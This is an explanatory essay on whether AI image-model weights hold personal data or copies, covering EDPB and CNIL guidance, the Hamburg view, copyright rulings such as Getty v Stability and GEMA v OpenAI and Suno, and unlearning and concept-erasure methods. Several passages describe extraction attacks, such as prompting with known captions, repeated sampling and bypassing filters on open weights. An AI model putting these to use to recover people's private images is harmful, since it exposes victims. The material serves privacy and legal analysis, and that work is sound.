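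An output filter can reduce only the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries, because someone who has the weights can run them without the filter. The EDPB therefore tells authorities to consider direct access to the model, and to expect a public model to resist attacks better than one that only employees can reach.

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. It can point to how it chose and filtered its sources, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks in testing. Those tests are evidence only about the attacks they covered. If the developer's documents do not let an authority confirm that it took effective measures, the authority can find that it breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. This helps Quist, who does not have the training set or, if the model is closed, the weights.

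### Models made to depict one person

The two likelihoods apply to models not designed to provide personal data about people in the training set. The EDPB holds that a model designed to do so cannot be anonymous, so no extraction test is necessary. One of its examples is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic that voice.

A person-specific adapter does the same with a face. The man from Quist's cycling club trained his adapter to produce pictures of her. It does nothing until someone loads it together with the general model, but anyone can download that model, so loading the two together is a means that people are likely to use. Merging the adapter into a full-size model would not change the answer either, because the purpose would still be to produce pictures of her.

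The GDPR may not bind him while he keeps the adapter to himself, because it exempts purely personal or household activities. That exemption would not cover offering the adapter to the public, and a site that hosts the file could not rely on it at all.

General models are less clear. The EDPB's other example is a model designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. A developer can say that it built its image generator to draw anything, and that the faces of named people are a side effect. That claim would be harder to defend if the developer advertised how well the generator draws celebrities.

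### CNIL's procedure

In January 2026, France's data protection authority, CNIL, published a method for applying the opinion. Under CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), every developer that trains a model on personal data has to check the model's status under the GDPR and document the analysis.

The developer first looks for warning signs that the model has memorized people's data:

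- **In the training set:** precise identifying data, rare or unusual records, and duplicates. CNIL names facial photographs as an example of identifying data, alongside names, voice clips, addresses and exact dates of birth.
- **In the model and its training:** many weights relative to the amount of data, signs of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), no guarantee such as differential privacy, and the use of personal data in further training.
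- **In its use:** a function that produces material similar to the training data, quick tests in which training data comes back, or published attacks that worked on comparable models.

One sign can be enough to require attack tests, but the absence of signs doesn't prove that a model is safe. An image generator trained on captioned web pictures shows several signs. Its training data includes faces and names and probably contains duplicates, and researchers have published successful attacks on similar models.

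The second step is to attack the model, starting with the easiest methods. The developer can prompt the model to see whether it reproduces training pictures. With harder attacks, the developer can try to determine whether a particular picture was in the training set, or to reconstruct training data from the model's behavior. If an easy attack succeeds, the developer can stop and assume that every type of data in the training set is equally exposed, or keep testing to find out which types are harder to extract.

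CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then on medical reports with patients' names removed. When simple prompts extract some of the public text, the hospital can either assume the medical reports are just as easy to extract or run stronger attacks to measure their exposure separately. A company that trains an image model on web pictures and then on customers' portraits would face the same choice.

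If the likelihood of extracting personal data is more than insignificant, the model falls under the GDPR. But CNIL allows a third step, in which a company builds the non-anonymous model into a system that protects it. Use of that system can fall outside the GDPR if the company shows that users cannot realistically obtain personal data, which always requires attack tests on the whole system. The system must prevent everyone, including malicious users, from accessing the model directly or recovering it through the system. The company can also restrict access, alter outputs and log user activity.

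If a developer keeps its weights private and reliably blocks every prompt that would produce Quist's photograph, its customers might be able to use the service without processing her data. The model is still not anonymous, so the developer still has duties for the weights on its own machines. A developer that publishes its weights cannot rely on blocking prompts, because users have direct access to the model.

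An analysis can also prove wrong. CNIL advises developers to recheck it regularly and to give users a way to report problems. If personal data comes out of the model, the developer should prevent further extraction and consider whether it has had a data breach. If a breach puts people at risk, the developer must report it to CNIL within 72 hours, and if the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. The developer is not necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and someone later invented an unforeseeable attack, but CNIL may still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

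### The Hamburg argument

The best-known case against treating weights as personal data is *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI) published five months before the EDPB's opinion. The paper concludes that large language models store no personal data, and that keeping one on a server is therefore not processing under the GDPR. On this view, people's rights would apply to the training data and to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model.

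The argument starts from how these models handle text. Software first splits the text into tokens, usually shorter than words, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts numbers that represent how tokens relate, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü" in a given context. The name is not stored as a unit, and the same tokens also appear in many other words.

The HmbBfDI then compared the links between tokens with data the EU's Court of Justice had treated as personal, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The link between "Mü" and "ller" reflects a pattern in German and reveals nothing about a woman called Mia Müller. On this view, the information does not relate to anyone, so it makes no difference how easily someone could extract it.

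The HmbBfDI also responded to the extraction experiments. It argued that a model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and that an attacker needs the training data, which developers rarely publish, to show that the model memorized the statement. One research team had put the cost of an attack at $200, but that covered only the 25 million queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Getting around a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany, and EU case law disregards methods that are illegal or take disproportionate effort.

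The authority also did not accept that training resembles encryption. No key can restore a training set from a model the way a decryption key completely restores an encrypted file.

Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data merely because it is based on data about people. A practical argument also supports this view. If weights are personal data, everyone who downloads an open model may take on legal duties toward huge numbers of strangers whose data they cannot see, list or correct.

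The token argument has a weakness, however, because fragments that mean nothing individually can mean something together. A medical report reveals information about a patient even though none of its individual letters does. The encryption argument is also weaker than it seems, for a similar reason. JPEG compression permanently discards information too, but a compressed portrait is still a portrait. Quist also needs only one picture to be recoverable, not the whole training set.

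### Whether it carries over to pictures

The HmbBfDI limited its paper to language models, but part of its reasoning extends to image generators. Their weights are also numbers that every training picture has adjusted, the software also splits a caption such as "Dervla Quist" into tokens, and nobody can identify which weights hold her face.

The argument about extraction applies poorly to images. A model could easily produce a short sentence like "Mia Müller has lied" by chance, but a near-exact copy of a particular photograph is not a coincidence. Anyone who has the original photograph can also confirm the copy without the training set by comparing the two, as Webster did with Midjourney.

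The argument about how much effort extraction takes also confuses finding a caption that works with using a known one. The researchers who extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion had to generate a huge number of images because they did not know which captions would work. Someone who knows the right caption only has to type it, perhaps a few times. In Quist's case, the person most likely to know it is the former partner who wrote it.

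### Hamburg's change of position

The HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data protection authority, no longer applies its 2024 view. The change came to light in May 2025, when a consumer organization asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch writes in *AI hot mess* that the authority abandoned the view during the hearing. She relied on two people who attended, one of them from the side suing Meta. The official minutes record only that the authority made a statement. Pesch (2025) later described the change as explicit.

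Five days after the hearing, the HmbBfDI told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data, which included photos, is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that current technology cannot remove its influence. This does not quite contradict the 2024 paper, because data can influence a model without being stored in it. But it suggests that the model retains some connection to the people whose data trained it.

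In March 2026, the HmbBfDI confirmed in its annual report, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), that the EDPB's opinion had replaced the "Hamburg theses" and that the authority now applies the opinion. It did not call the theses wrong. It reads the opinion as stressing safeguards in the system around the model, and focuses its supervision on them. The theses had a similar focus, comparing the model to an engine and the system to the vehicle.

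When it reviewed LLMoin, a text assistant for Hamburg's civil servants, for example, the authority examined whether filters and built-in instructions limited the risk of someone extracting personal data from the underlying model. It found them sufficient for internal use by a limited group. A public image generator would be a harder case, but an authority with these priorities might well accept a filter that blocks Quist's photograph without requiring changes to the weights.

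### Britain and California

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, which defines personal data in essentially the same way. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has advised since 2020 that some models contain personal data. In December 2024, responding to a consultation on generative AI, the ICO rejected the argument that a generative model cannot raise data protection issues because it does not "store" personal data. Such a model may retain training data in a form that lets people retrieve it. The ICO would therefore also assess each model individually.

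The office usually tests anonymity by considering whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone from the data. This intruder is assumed to be reasonably competent, but to have no special hacking skills and to commit no crimes. Such a person could easily type a name and an old caption into an image generator, but might not be able to analyze the weights directly.

Since January 1, 2025, when AB 1008 took effect, California's privacy act has recognized that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This leaves little room to argue that a model contains only tokens and not personal information, because the wording covers systems based on what they can output.

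However, the wording refers to systems, not to models or weights. A company could argue that a system with a reliable filter is no longer capable of producing Quist's picture, or that a weights file alone is not a system. The act also protects only California residents, so it would not help Quist, who lives in Cork. It applies mainly to larger businesses and excludes much information that is lawfully public.

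### Whose data makes the picture possible

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which will replace guidance from 2014. It invited public comments until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft treats an AI model as aggregate data, meaning data about groups that contains no individual records. Such data can still reveal something about one person, in which case the question is whether the information comes from that person's own data or from general knowledge about people.

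The most precise method in the draft compares weights trained on the full dataset with weights trained on the same dataset without Quist's pictures. If someone can obtain her face from the first set of weights but not the second, the first set relates to her. If they can obtain it equally well from both, the result did not depend on her data.

Comparing the two versions separates the four ways a model could depict Quist. A memorized photograph or a learned likeness would disappear in the version trained without pictures of her, and so would the likeness in an adapter if its maker had no pictures of her. But when a patient uploads Quist's clinic portrait to a nudify site, both versions produce the same fake, because it doesn't depend on training pictures of her. The fake is personal data about Quist, but the uploaded portrait doesn't make the weights personal data.

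Retraining a large generator to make this comparison would usually cost too much. A developer can instead try to trace how the model arrived at the result. If neither is possible, the EDPB lets the developer show that the same result could have come from general knowledge. A developer could show this for an average-looking body but not for a recognizable face.

### The same weights in different hands

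The draft also applies *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The agency had the key linking the codes to names, but Deloitte did not.

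The court accepted that data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. But the agency still had to tell people that it would pass on their comments, because the comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them. In the same way, a developer that collects Quist's captioned photograph still has duties at that stage, even if its future customers won't know who she is.

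The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had already applied similar thinking to language models. It argued that a model holds memorized data in coded form and that the prompt is the key, so each use of the model needs its own assessment. If a general image model has memorized Quist's photograph, the draft guidelines would probably lead to these results:

| Holder of the weights | What the holder can do | Personal data about Quist? |
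|---|---|---|
| Developer that kept the training set | Look up the caption and run it | Yes |
| Cloud company running the model on the developer's instructions | Perhaps nothing on its own | Yes, because the developer's position decides |
| Anyone who downloads open weights | Type her name, or pass the file to someone who knows the caption | Probably |
| Factory with a locked copy inside a machine that only checks parts | Nothing realistic | Possibly not |

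The same weights can therefore be personal data for one holder and not for another, but mainly when access is tightly controlled. Under the draft, data is also personal for a holder who is reasonably likely to pass it to someone able to identify the person. People copy and repost open weights all the time, so a hobbyist who has never heard of Quist could hold her personal data because the file may reach someone who can identify her.

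The draft also weakens the argument that extraction can be disregarded because it is difficult or illegal. The EDPB includes partners, friends, colleagues and criminals among the people whose knowledge may matter. It generally assumes that people obey the law, but evidence that they ignore a prohibition in comparable situations can overturn that assumption. Such evidence is easy to find for intimate-image abuse. License terms that forbid users to extract training data do not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection.

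The European Commission has proposed a new definition of personal data as part of a package to simplify EU digital rules. The HmbBfDI considers this change too fundamental for a package meant to cut bureaucracy.

Weights that were anonymous also become personal data if a new method makes extraction realistic, even though the weights themselves haven't changed. The company is then responsible for whatever it does with them from then on. In 2026 Sharma and Martiniani recovered memorized pictures from a four-year-old model without using any captions, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make such attacks easier.

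## What courts have said about copies inside weights

The question of what weights contain has come up mostly in copyright cases, because a copyright owner usually has to show that somebody reproduced the work. In November 2025, two courts reached opposite results within a week. The English High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not a copy of Getty Images' photographs, and a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics. The Munich approach would help Dervla Quist more, but only if she owns the copyright in her 2019 photograph, which depends on who took it.

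### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty had abandoned most of its original case by the time of the English judgment on November 4, 2025. It dropped its training claim because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Blocking the prompts would have left any memorized picture in the weights.

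Getty's main remaining copyright claim was about bringing Stable Diffusion into the UK. British law prohibits commercially importing or distributing an "article" that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Pirated DVDs are a typical example. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify, but the article also has to be a copy. Smith accepted that Getty's photographs had altered the weights during training, but found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). In Smith's view, the weights were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability* mentions an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, in which a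 memory chip had briefly held a copy of a video game, whereas Smith found that the weights had never held a copy of Getty's photographs.

This finding about image generators is narrower than it sounds, because Getty did not argue before the High Court of Justice that the model stored its photographs. Smith therefore did not have to decide what follows if a model can reproduce one, even though researchers had published pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion almost three years earlier. A woman who could show a court that the model reproduces her own photograph would have an argument that Getty did not make.

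Getty appealed. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word when asked simple questions. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely agreed, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

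The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers. PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They concluded that the models' weights contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. EU copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", so it did not matter that the weights hold only probabilities.

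OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyze them by computer. The Munich Regional Court held that the exception covers copies made while assembling a training set but not the copies that end up in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also held that GEMA was entitled to damages and information about the use of the lyrics. The storage ban goes further than the laws against nudification tools because, on the court's reasoning, OpenAI could not comply by filtering outputs. It would have to change the models or keep them off German servers. The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

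GEMA lost on one claim, that the chatbot had violated the authors' general personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Misattributing lyrics is very different from generating a nude of someone, so the dismissal has little bearing on intimate images. German personality rights can be powerful in intimate-image cases. In 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld an order requiring a photographer to delete intimate pictures of his former partner because keeping them against her will violated her rights, though that case concerned ordinary files rather than model weights.

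### GEMA v Suno

On July 31, 2026, the same Munich chamber extended its reasoning to music in a case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from text prompts. According to an analysis published by Conventus Law, GEMA had entered the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but nothing about their melody, harmony or rhythm. It repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and the generator eventually produced recognizable versions of the originals.

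Suno argued that GEMA had provoked these results. The court distinguished open-ended prompts from "steering" ones, which push the model toward a particular result. The same lyrics can be set to entirely different music, so if an output had the original melody, the melody must have come from the model. Repeating a prompt isn't steering either, because it doesn't change the probabilities. One matching output per song was therefore enough to prove memorization.

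The court also did not require an exact copy. In the OpenAI case it had described the lyrics as taken over "completely", but Suno's model discards fine detail by design. The judges compared this to an MP3 file, which omits sounds people can't hear, and compared the way the songs are scattered across the weights to a type of JPEG. They held that a model has memorized a work if its weights contain part of the work's content as well as general patterns.

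In Majhi and Bagchi's audit of Stable Diffusion, most copies kept the layout of the training picture but changed its details. Under the Suno ruling, the training picture could still count as being in the weights if the output recognizably reproduced its creative elements.

The court held that Suno infringed copyright by offering the model to the public, before any user had retrieved a song. It also held that if developers can't prevent memorization with current technology, the mining exception doesn't cover training on protected works. This puts the whole risk on the developer. It would be a drastic rule for image generators, since no developer can easily prove that its model has memorized nothing. The ruling was not final when the court issued it.

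### Whether the weights are too small to hold pictures

Suno also argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of its training data. Stability AI could make the same argument more strongly because, according to the figures in the Getty case, the training images took up 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of about 64,000 to 1.

If the average image takes up 100 kilobytes, the training set contains 2.2 billion images, and the weights have about 1.6 bytes for each, roughly enough for a letter and a half of text. No compression method could fit a recognizable copy of every image into the weights.

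But that is only an average, and a model can store more about some pictures than others. A 3.44-gigabyte file has room for 34,400 images of 100 kilobytes each. At that size, the 109 near-copies that Nasr and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion would take up about 11 megabytes, or 0.3% of the file, and Quist's photograph would take up 0.003%.

These figures are rough because a model does not set aside part of its weights for each picture. The same weights are also used to draw bicycles and landscapes, which leaves less room for copies, but a picture takes up less room if the model can build most of it from elements it can already draw. The calculation shows only that a few copies could fit, and the evidence that some are there comes from the extraction tests.

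The Munich court answered Suno in much the same way. GEMA had claimed only that the model stored six songs, not that it stored everything, and research shows that a model is more likely to retain works that appear often in its training set.

### How easily a copy has to come out

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A disk holding the weights fits that definition if someone can run the model and get the work back.

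They also reject the comparison with a video recorder. Courts have often treated recorders as neutral tools because they record any program equally well, but a model is much better at producing some outputs than others because of what it learned from its training data. A user who gets a particular photograph by typing a short caption did not supply that photograph.

The main objection is that this stretches the idea of a copy too far. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post, criticizes the OpenAI ruling for treating hidden statistical patterns as equivalent to fixed copies merely because someone could reconstruct a work from them. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* also questions whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction.

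The part about perception is weak, because people also need software to perceive an MP3 or a JPEG. The part about probability is harder to answer, because a model might produce a song once in 176 attempts or once in a billion, and courts need a way to decide when the chance is too small to count.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that American courts will find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They expect this result under current law but find it unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Stability AI, in some generative AI cases, and Cooper co-wrote the earlier argument with Grimmelmann. They count more than a hundred pending American lawsuits over generative AI. Whether information that only might reproduce a work is a copy of it is a new question in copyright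 law, and the Munich court also left it open when it applied US law to Suno's training.

Whether a copy is "straightforward" to produce is a poor test for intimate images. If each attempt has a probability p of producing the picture, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one success in 176, someone who generates 500 images has a 94% chance of getting the picture. A music fan would stream the song long before making that many attempts, but an abuser can leave a computer running overnight and needs only one success, because he can save the picture and post it. The Munich court held that the songs were in the model despite the repeated prompts, but rejected a narrower claim that Suno let users access them whenever they chose.

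### The EU's Court of Justice

The EU's highest court could settle the question for all member states, but it may not do so in its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*. In that case, a Hungarian web publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its news articles. Two of the questions before the court concern training.

Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the judges, recommended on November 3, 2026, that they not answer those two questions. The questions were hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar added that the mining exception generally allows training on protected works, according to a CJEU press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he also discusses the trained model itself but warns that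 some views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, they will leave open whether memorization is reproduction. The Munich chamber did not refer that question to them in either of its cases. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that the chamber considered a referral unnecessary in the OpenAI case.

### Copyright as a remedy for a victim

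Copyright in a photograph normally belongs first to the person who took it, or to that person's employer if it was taken as part of the job. Appearing in a photograph doesn't by itself give someone copyright in it. If Quist took the 2019 photograph herself and sent it to her partner, she still owns the copyright. If he took it, he owns the copyright and is the one entitled to object to copies, even though he posted the picture. She would have to persuade him to transfer the copyright to her, perhaps as part of a settlement.

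| Picture | Usual copyright owner | Could a copyright claim reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 nude, taken by Quist | Quist | Yes, if the model memorized it and the court follows Munich |
| 2019 nude, taken by her former partner | The former partner | Only if he sues or transfers his rights |
| Newspaper pictures behind a learned likeness | Newspapers or photographers | No, unless the model also memorized one of them |
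| Instagram pictures used for the adapter | Whoever took each one | Only if the adapter memorized one |
| Clinic portrait uploaded to a nudify site | The photographer or the clinic | No, the weights need not contain it |

If she took the photograph herself, in Germany she could enter her name and the old caption and see whether it appears. This prompt would probably count as open-ended, because it doesn't describe the pose, the room or the lighting. One close match might be enough. She would have to give the court the original for comparison, and so show an intimate picture to more strangers. She would also need a connection to Germany, such as a copy of the model on a German server. GEMA could sue there over training in the United States, but only because of a special rule for collecting societies.

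If she won, she could ask for an order like the one against OpenAI, which prohibits storage as well as output. She would not have to prove that the picture meets a legal definition of nudity or that anyone can identify her in it. Damages would be a weaker part of the remedy, because in copyright cases they often depend on lost sales or the price of a license, and neither reflects the harm of having a private nude reproduced.

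In the United States, a copyright owner can send a takedown notice to a site that hosts an infringing copy. Quist could send one to a site that shows the photograph, but she would have to convince someone that the weights file is a copy before she could use one against a site that offers it for download. Owners of American works generally have to register them before suing, which normally means sending the photograph to the US Copyright Office.

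A developer could also argue fair use, the American defense for certain unlicensed copying. Two California rulings in 2025 accepted it for training language models, but in those cases the training material had not reappeared in the outputs. Quist's case would differ on that point, and courts are usually less willing to excuse copying of unpublished work. The developer could reply that she has no market for the photograph that copying could damage.

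Copyright also protects the wrong thing for most victims, because it covers the photographer's choices, such as framing and lighting, but not the subject's face. A model might infringe Quist's copyright by reproducing the composition of her selfie with another woman's face, but it could harm her far more by putting her recognizable face on an invented nude, which need not copy any protected work. A learned likeness therefore falls outside copyright even under the Munich rulings.

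Copyright can sometimes help remove pictures made from a supplied photo, although it doesn't reach the weights. When nudify software replaces only the clothes, the fake contains most of the original photograph. If the original was a selfie, its subject owns the copyright and can demand the fake's removal. For the clinic portrait, Quist would have to ask the clinic or its photographer to make that demand.

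## What retraining, unlearning and filters can remove

If a court ordered a developer to stop storing Dervla Quist's 2019 photograph in its model's weights, the developer could not simply delete it, because no separate group of weights holds the photograph. Training a new model without the photograph would certainly remove its influence, but might cost as much as the original training. Cheaper methods change the existing weights or filter the output, and they can work well while the developer runs the model itself. Once other people have the weights, they can switch the filters off. In the main test of how long erasure lasts, faces erased with most methods returned after ordinary further training.

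### Removal and suppression

People use "unlearning" for two goals, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls removal and suppression. Removal means that particular training data no longer influences the weights. Suppression means that the model, or the system around it, is less likely to show particular content.

If a developer blocks every prompt that produces Quist's photograph, the photograph stays in the weights, and even a model retrained without it may still have learned her likeness from newspaper portraits. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that could draw Mickey Mouse when prompted with the name, although its training set showed the character only in people's personal photographs.

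### Retraining and sharding

Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning. Training involves randomness, so two runs on the same pictures give different weights, and nobody can say exactly what the weights would have been without one picture. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define a picture as unlearned if the method is exactly as likely to produce each possible model as training without the picture would be.

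Retraining meets this definition, but it takes a lot of computing time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stability AI used 150,000 GPU-hours to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images. That is about 17 years on a single graphics processor, and no developer will repeat it for each person who complains.

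Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain only part of a model:

1. The developer splits the training set into parts called shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing.
3. When someone uses the system, software combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. When someone asks for an item's removal, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

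The developer can also save copies of each model during training and restart from the last copy saved before the item was used. For a single request, this makes retraining up to 1.5 times as fast on average.

With 20 equal shards, one request affects one shard, or 5% of the training. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Each request has a 19 in 20 chance of missing a particular shard, so 50 randomly spread requests all miss it with a probability of (1 − 1/20)⁵⁰, or about 8%. The expected share of the training that the developer has to repeat is therefore

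1 − (1 − 1/20)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

This assumes that the developer handles the 50 requests in one batch. If it retrained a shard after every request, it would do 50 × 5% = 250% of the original work. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the time savings from sharding disappear once the requests outnumber the shards by about three to one.

Duplicates make this worse for the people most at risk. If one woman's photograph had 100 near-copies, as most of the pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion did, spread at random over 20 shards, her request alone would affect more than 99% of the training. A developer could avoid this by putting near-copies in the same shard, but it would have to find them before training.

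Sharding also makes models worse at difficult tasks, because each model learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested it on classifiers, which sort items into categories. With 20 shards, retraining was 4.63 times as fast for a classifier of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for one that read digits, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For a classifier of photographs with 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public data made the loss of accuracy much smaller, but then the public data isn't in any shard.

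Image generators are harder still, partly because software cannot take a majority vote on what a picture should look like. *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023) proposes training diffusion models in compartments so that a removal request does not mean discarding the whole model. But such methods must be in place before training starts, so they can't help with generators already in use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning research, describes a further limit. More shards mean more models to train and maintain, while fewer shards mean more retraining for each request, and both workloads grow with the dataset.

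### Removing one memorized picture

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights. Two simple ways to remove a picture work badly. The developer can continue training on all the other pictures and hope that the unwanted one fades, but this is slow. Or it can reverse the training on the unwanted picture, raising the loss instead of lowering it, but this soon ruins the model.

Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, combined the two. Suppose a developer wants to remove k of n training pictures. Let L_all be the average loss on all n pictures and L_out the average loss on the k unwanted ones. Their method adjusts the weights to minimize

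n/(n − k) · L_all − (1 + s) · k/(n − k) · L_out

When s is 0, this equals the average loss on the remaining pictures. A larger s pushes the model harder away from the unwanted ones. To keep the model stable, they chose s so that the second part affected the weights about a tenth as strongly as the first.

They first tried this on a model trained on 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, removing six faces in separate runs. To test the removal, they partly covered each face with noise, had the model restore it, and measured how closely the result matched the original. The average similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.36. Image quality, scored by how far the model's pictures were from real ones overall (lower is better), did not get worse. Reversing the training alone cut the similarity to 0.02 but raised the quality score from 30.3 to 334.3.

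The more relevant test used 45 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training picture. Alberti and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if none of 16 images generated after unlearning was a copy and image quality stayed acceptable. They succeeded with nearly 90% of the prompts. That is a good result for so little computation, but 16 images are too few to reassure a victim. A model that still produced the picture once in 100 attempts would produce no copies in 16 attempts 85% of the time.

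Applying the procedure to Quist's nude photograph would also be unpleasant, because a developer would have to generate the picture many times to remove it. For each prompt, Alberti and colleagues generated 128 images, used software to sort the copies from the rest, and trained on both groups. They also say the method may not satisfy copyright law because it uses the protected picture.

*ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that directs the model toward the training pictures most similar to the unwanted one. The paper reports a better balance between forgetting and image quality on four test sets, including one with Stable Diffusion. For a leaked nude, though, the most similar pictures could well be other people's leaked nudes.

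Some methods only appear to remove a memorized picture. Several research groups have switched off the few weights most closely linked to such a picture, which stops the usual caption from producing it. But *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that the picture remains in the weights and can still be recovered.

### Training a model away from a name

A learned likeness comes from many pictures, so there is no single one to remove. Developers can instead target the name, in what researchers call concept erasure. Gandikota and colleagues introduced a widely used method that needs no training pictures. It starts with two copies of the model and keeps one frozen. It then trains the other so that its noise prediction for the name matches this target:

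ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) ← ε_θ*(xₜ, t) − η · [ε_θ*(xₜ, t, c) − ε_θ*(xₜ, t)]

- θ* is the frozen original weights, and θ is the weights being trained.
- xₜ is a partly denoised image, and t is its noise level.
- c is the text to erase, such as a person's name.
- ε_θ*(xₜ, t) is the original model's noise prediction without any text.
- η is a positive number that sets how strongly to erase.

The part in square brackets is what the name adds to the original model's prediction. Normal generation amplifies this difference, but the training subtracts it, so the name steers the model away from the face it used to produce. The method makes 1,000 of these small adjustments, using images that the model generates itself.

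Gandikota and colleagues tested the erasure method on ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and French horns, training a separate model to erase each one. Before erasure, a classifier recognized the named object in 78.2% of the images. Afterward, it recognized the erased object in 12.6% of its images and the other nine in 63.2% of theirs, so erasing one object also made the models worse at drawing the others. A higher η increases both effects. When they erased nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of it and cut accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and cut accuracy by 34%.

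Erasure also depends on the text used to identify the person, because a model can associate a face with a nickname, a job or another spelling, as Verma and colleagues found with Thandiwe Newton. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) compares erasing celebrities by name alone with erasing them through 20 sets of varied prompts. With one existing method, varied prompts more than halved a score for how much of the celebrity remained, from 29.45 to 13.53.

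### What happens to similar faces

Erasing one thing tends to damage whatever the model represents in a similar way. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that better algorithms cannot fully solve this. They look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an image, and measure how far those for "horse" overlap with those for "donkey". Under assumptions that they checked experimentally, they prove that

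γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here γ is how much the erasure disturbs the activations for other content, and κ is the share of the target's activations that overlap with those. The highest chance that any prompt still produces the target is ε, and L is a constant for how sharply the images can change when the activations change. If κ is above 0, a developer can't reduce ε to zero without some damage to other content, and the minimum damage grows in proportion to κ.

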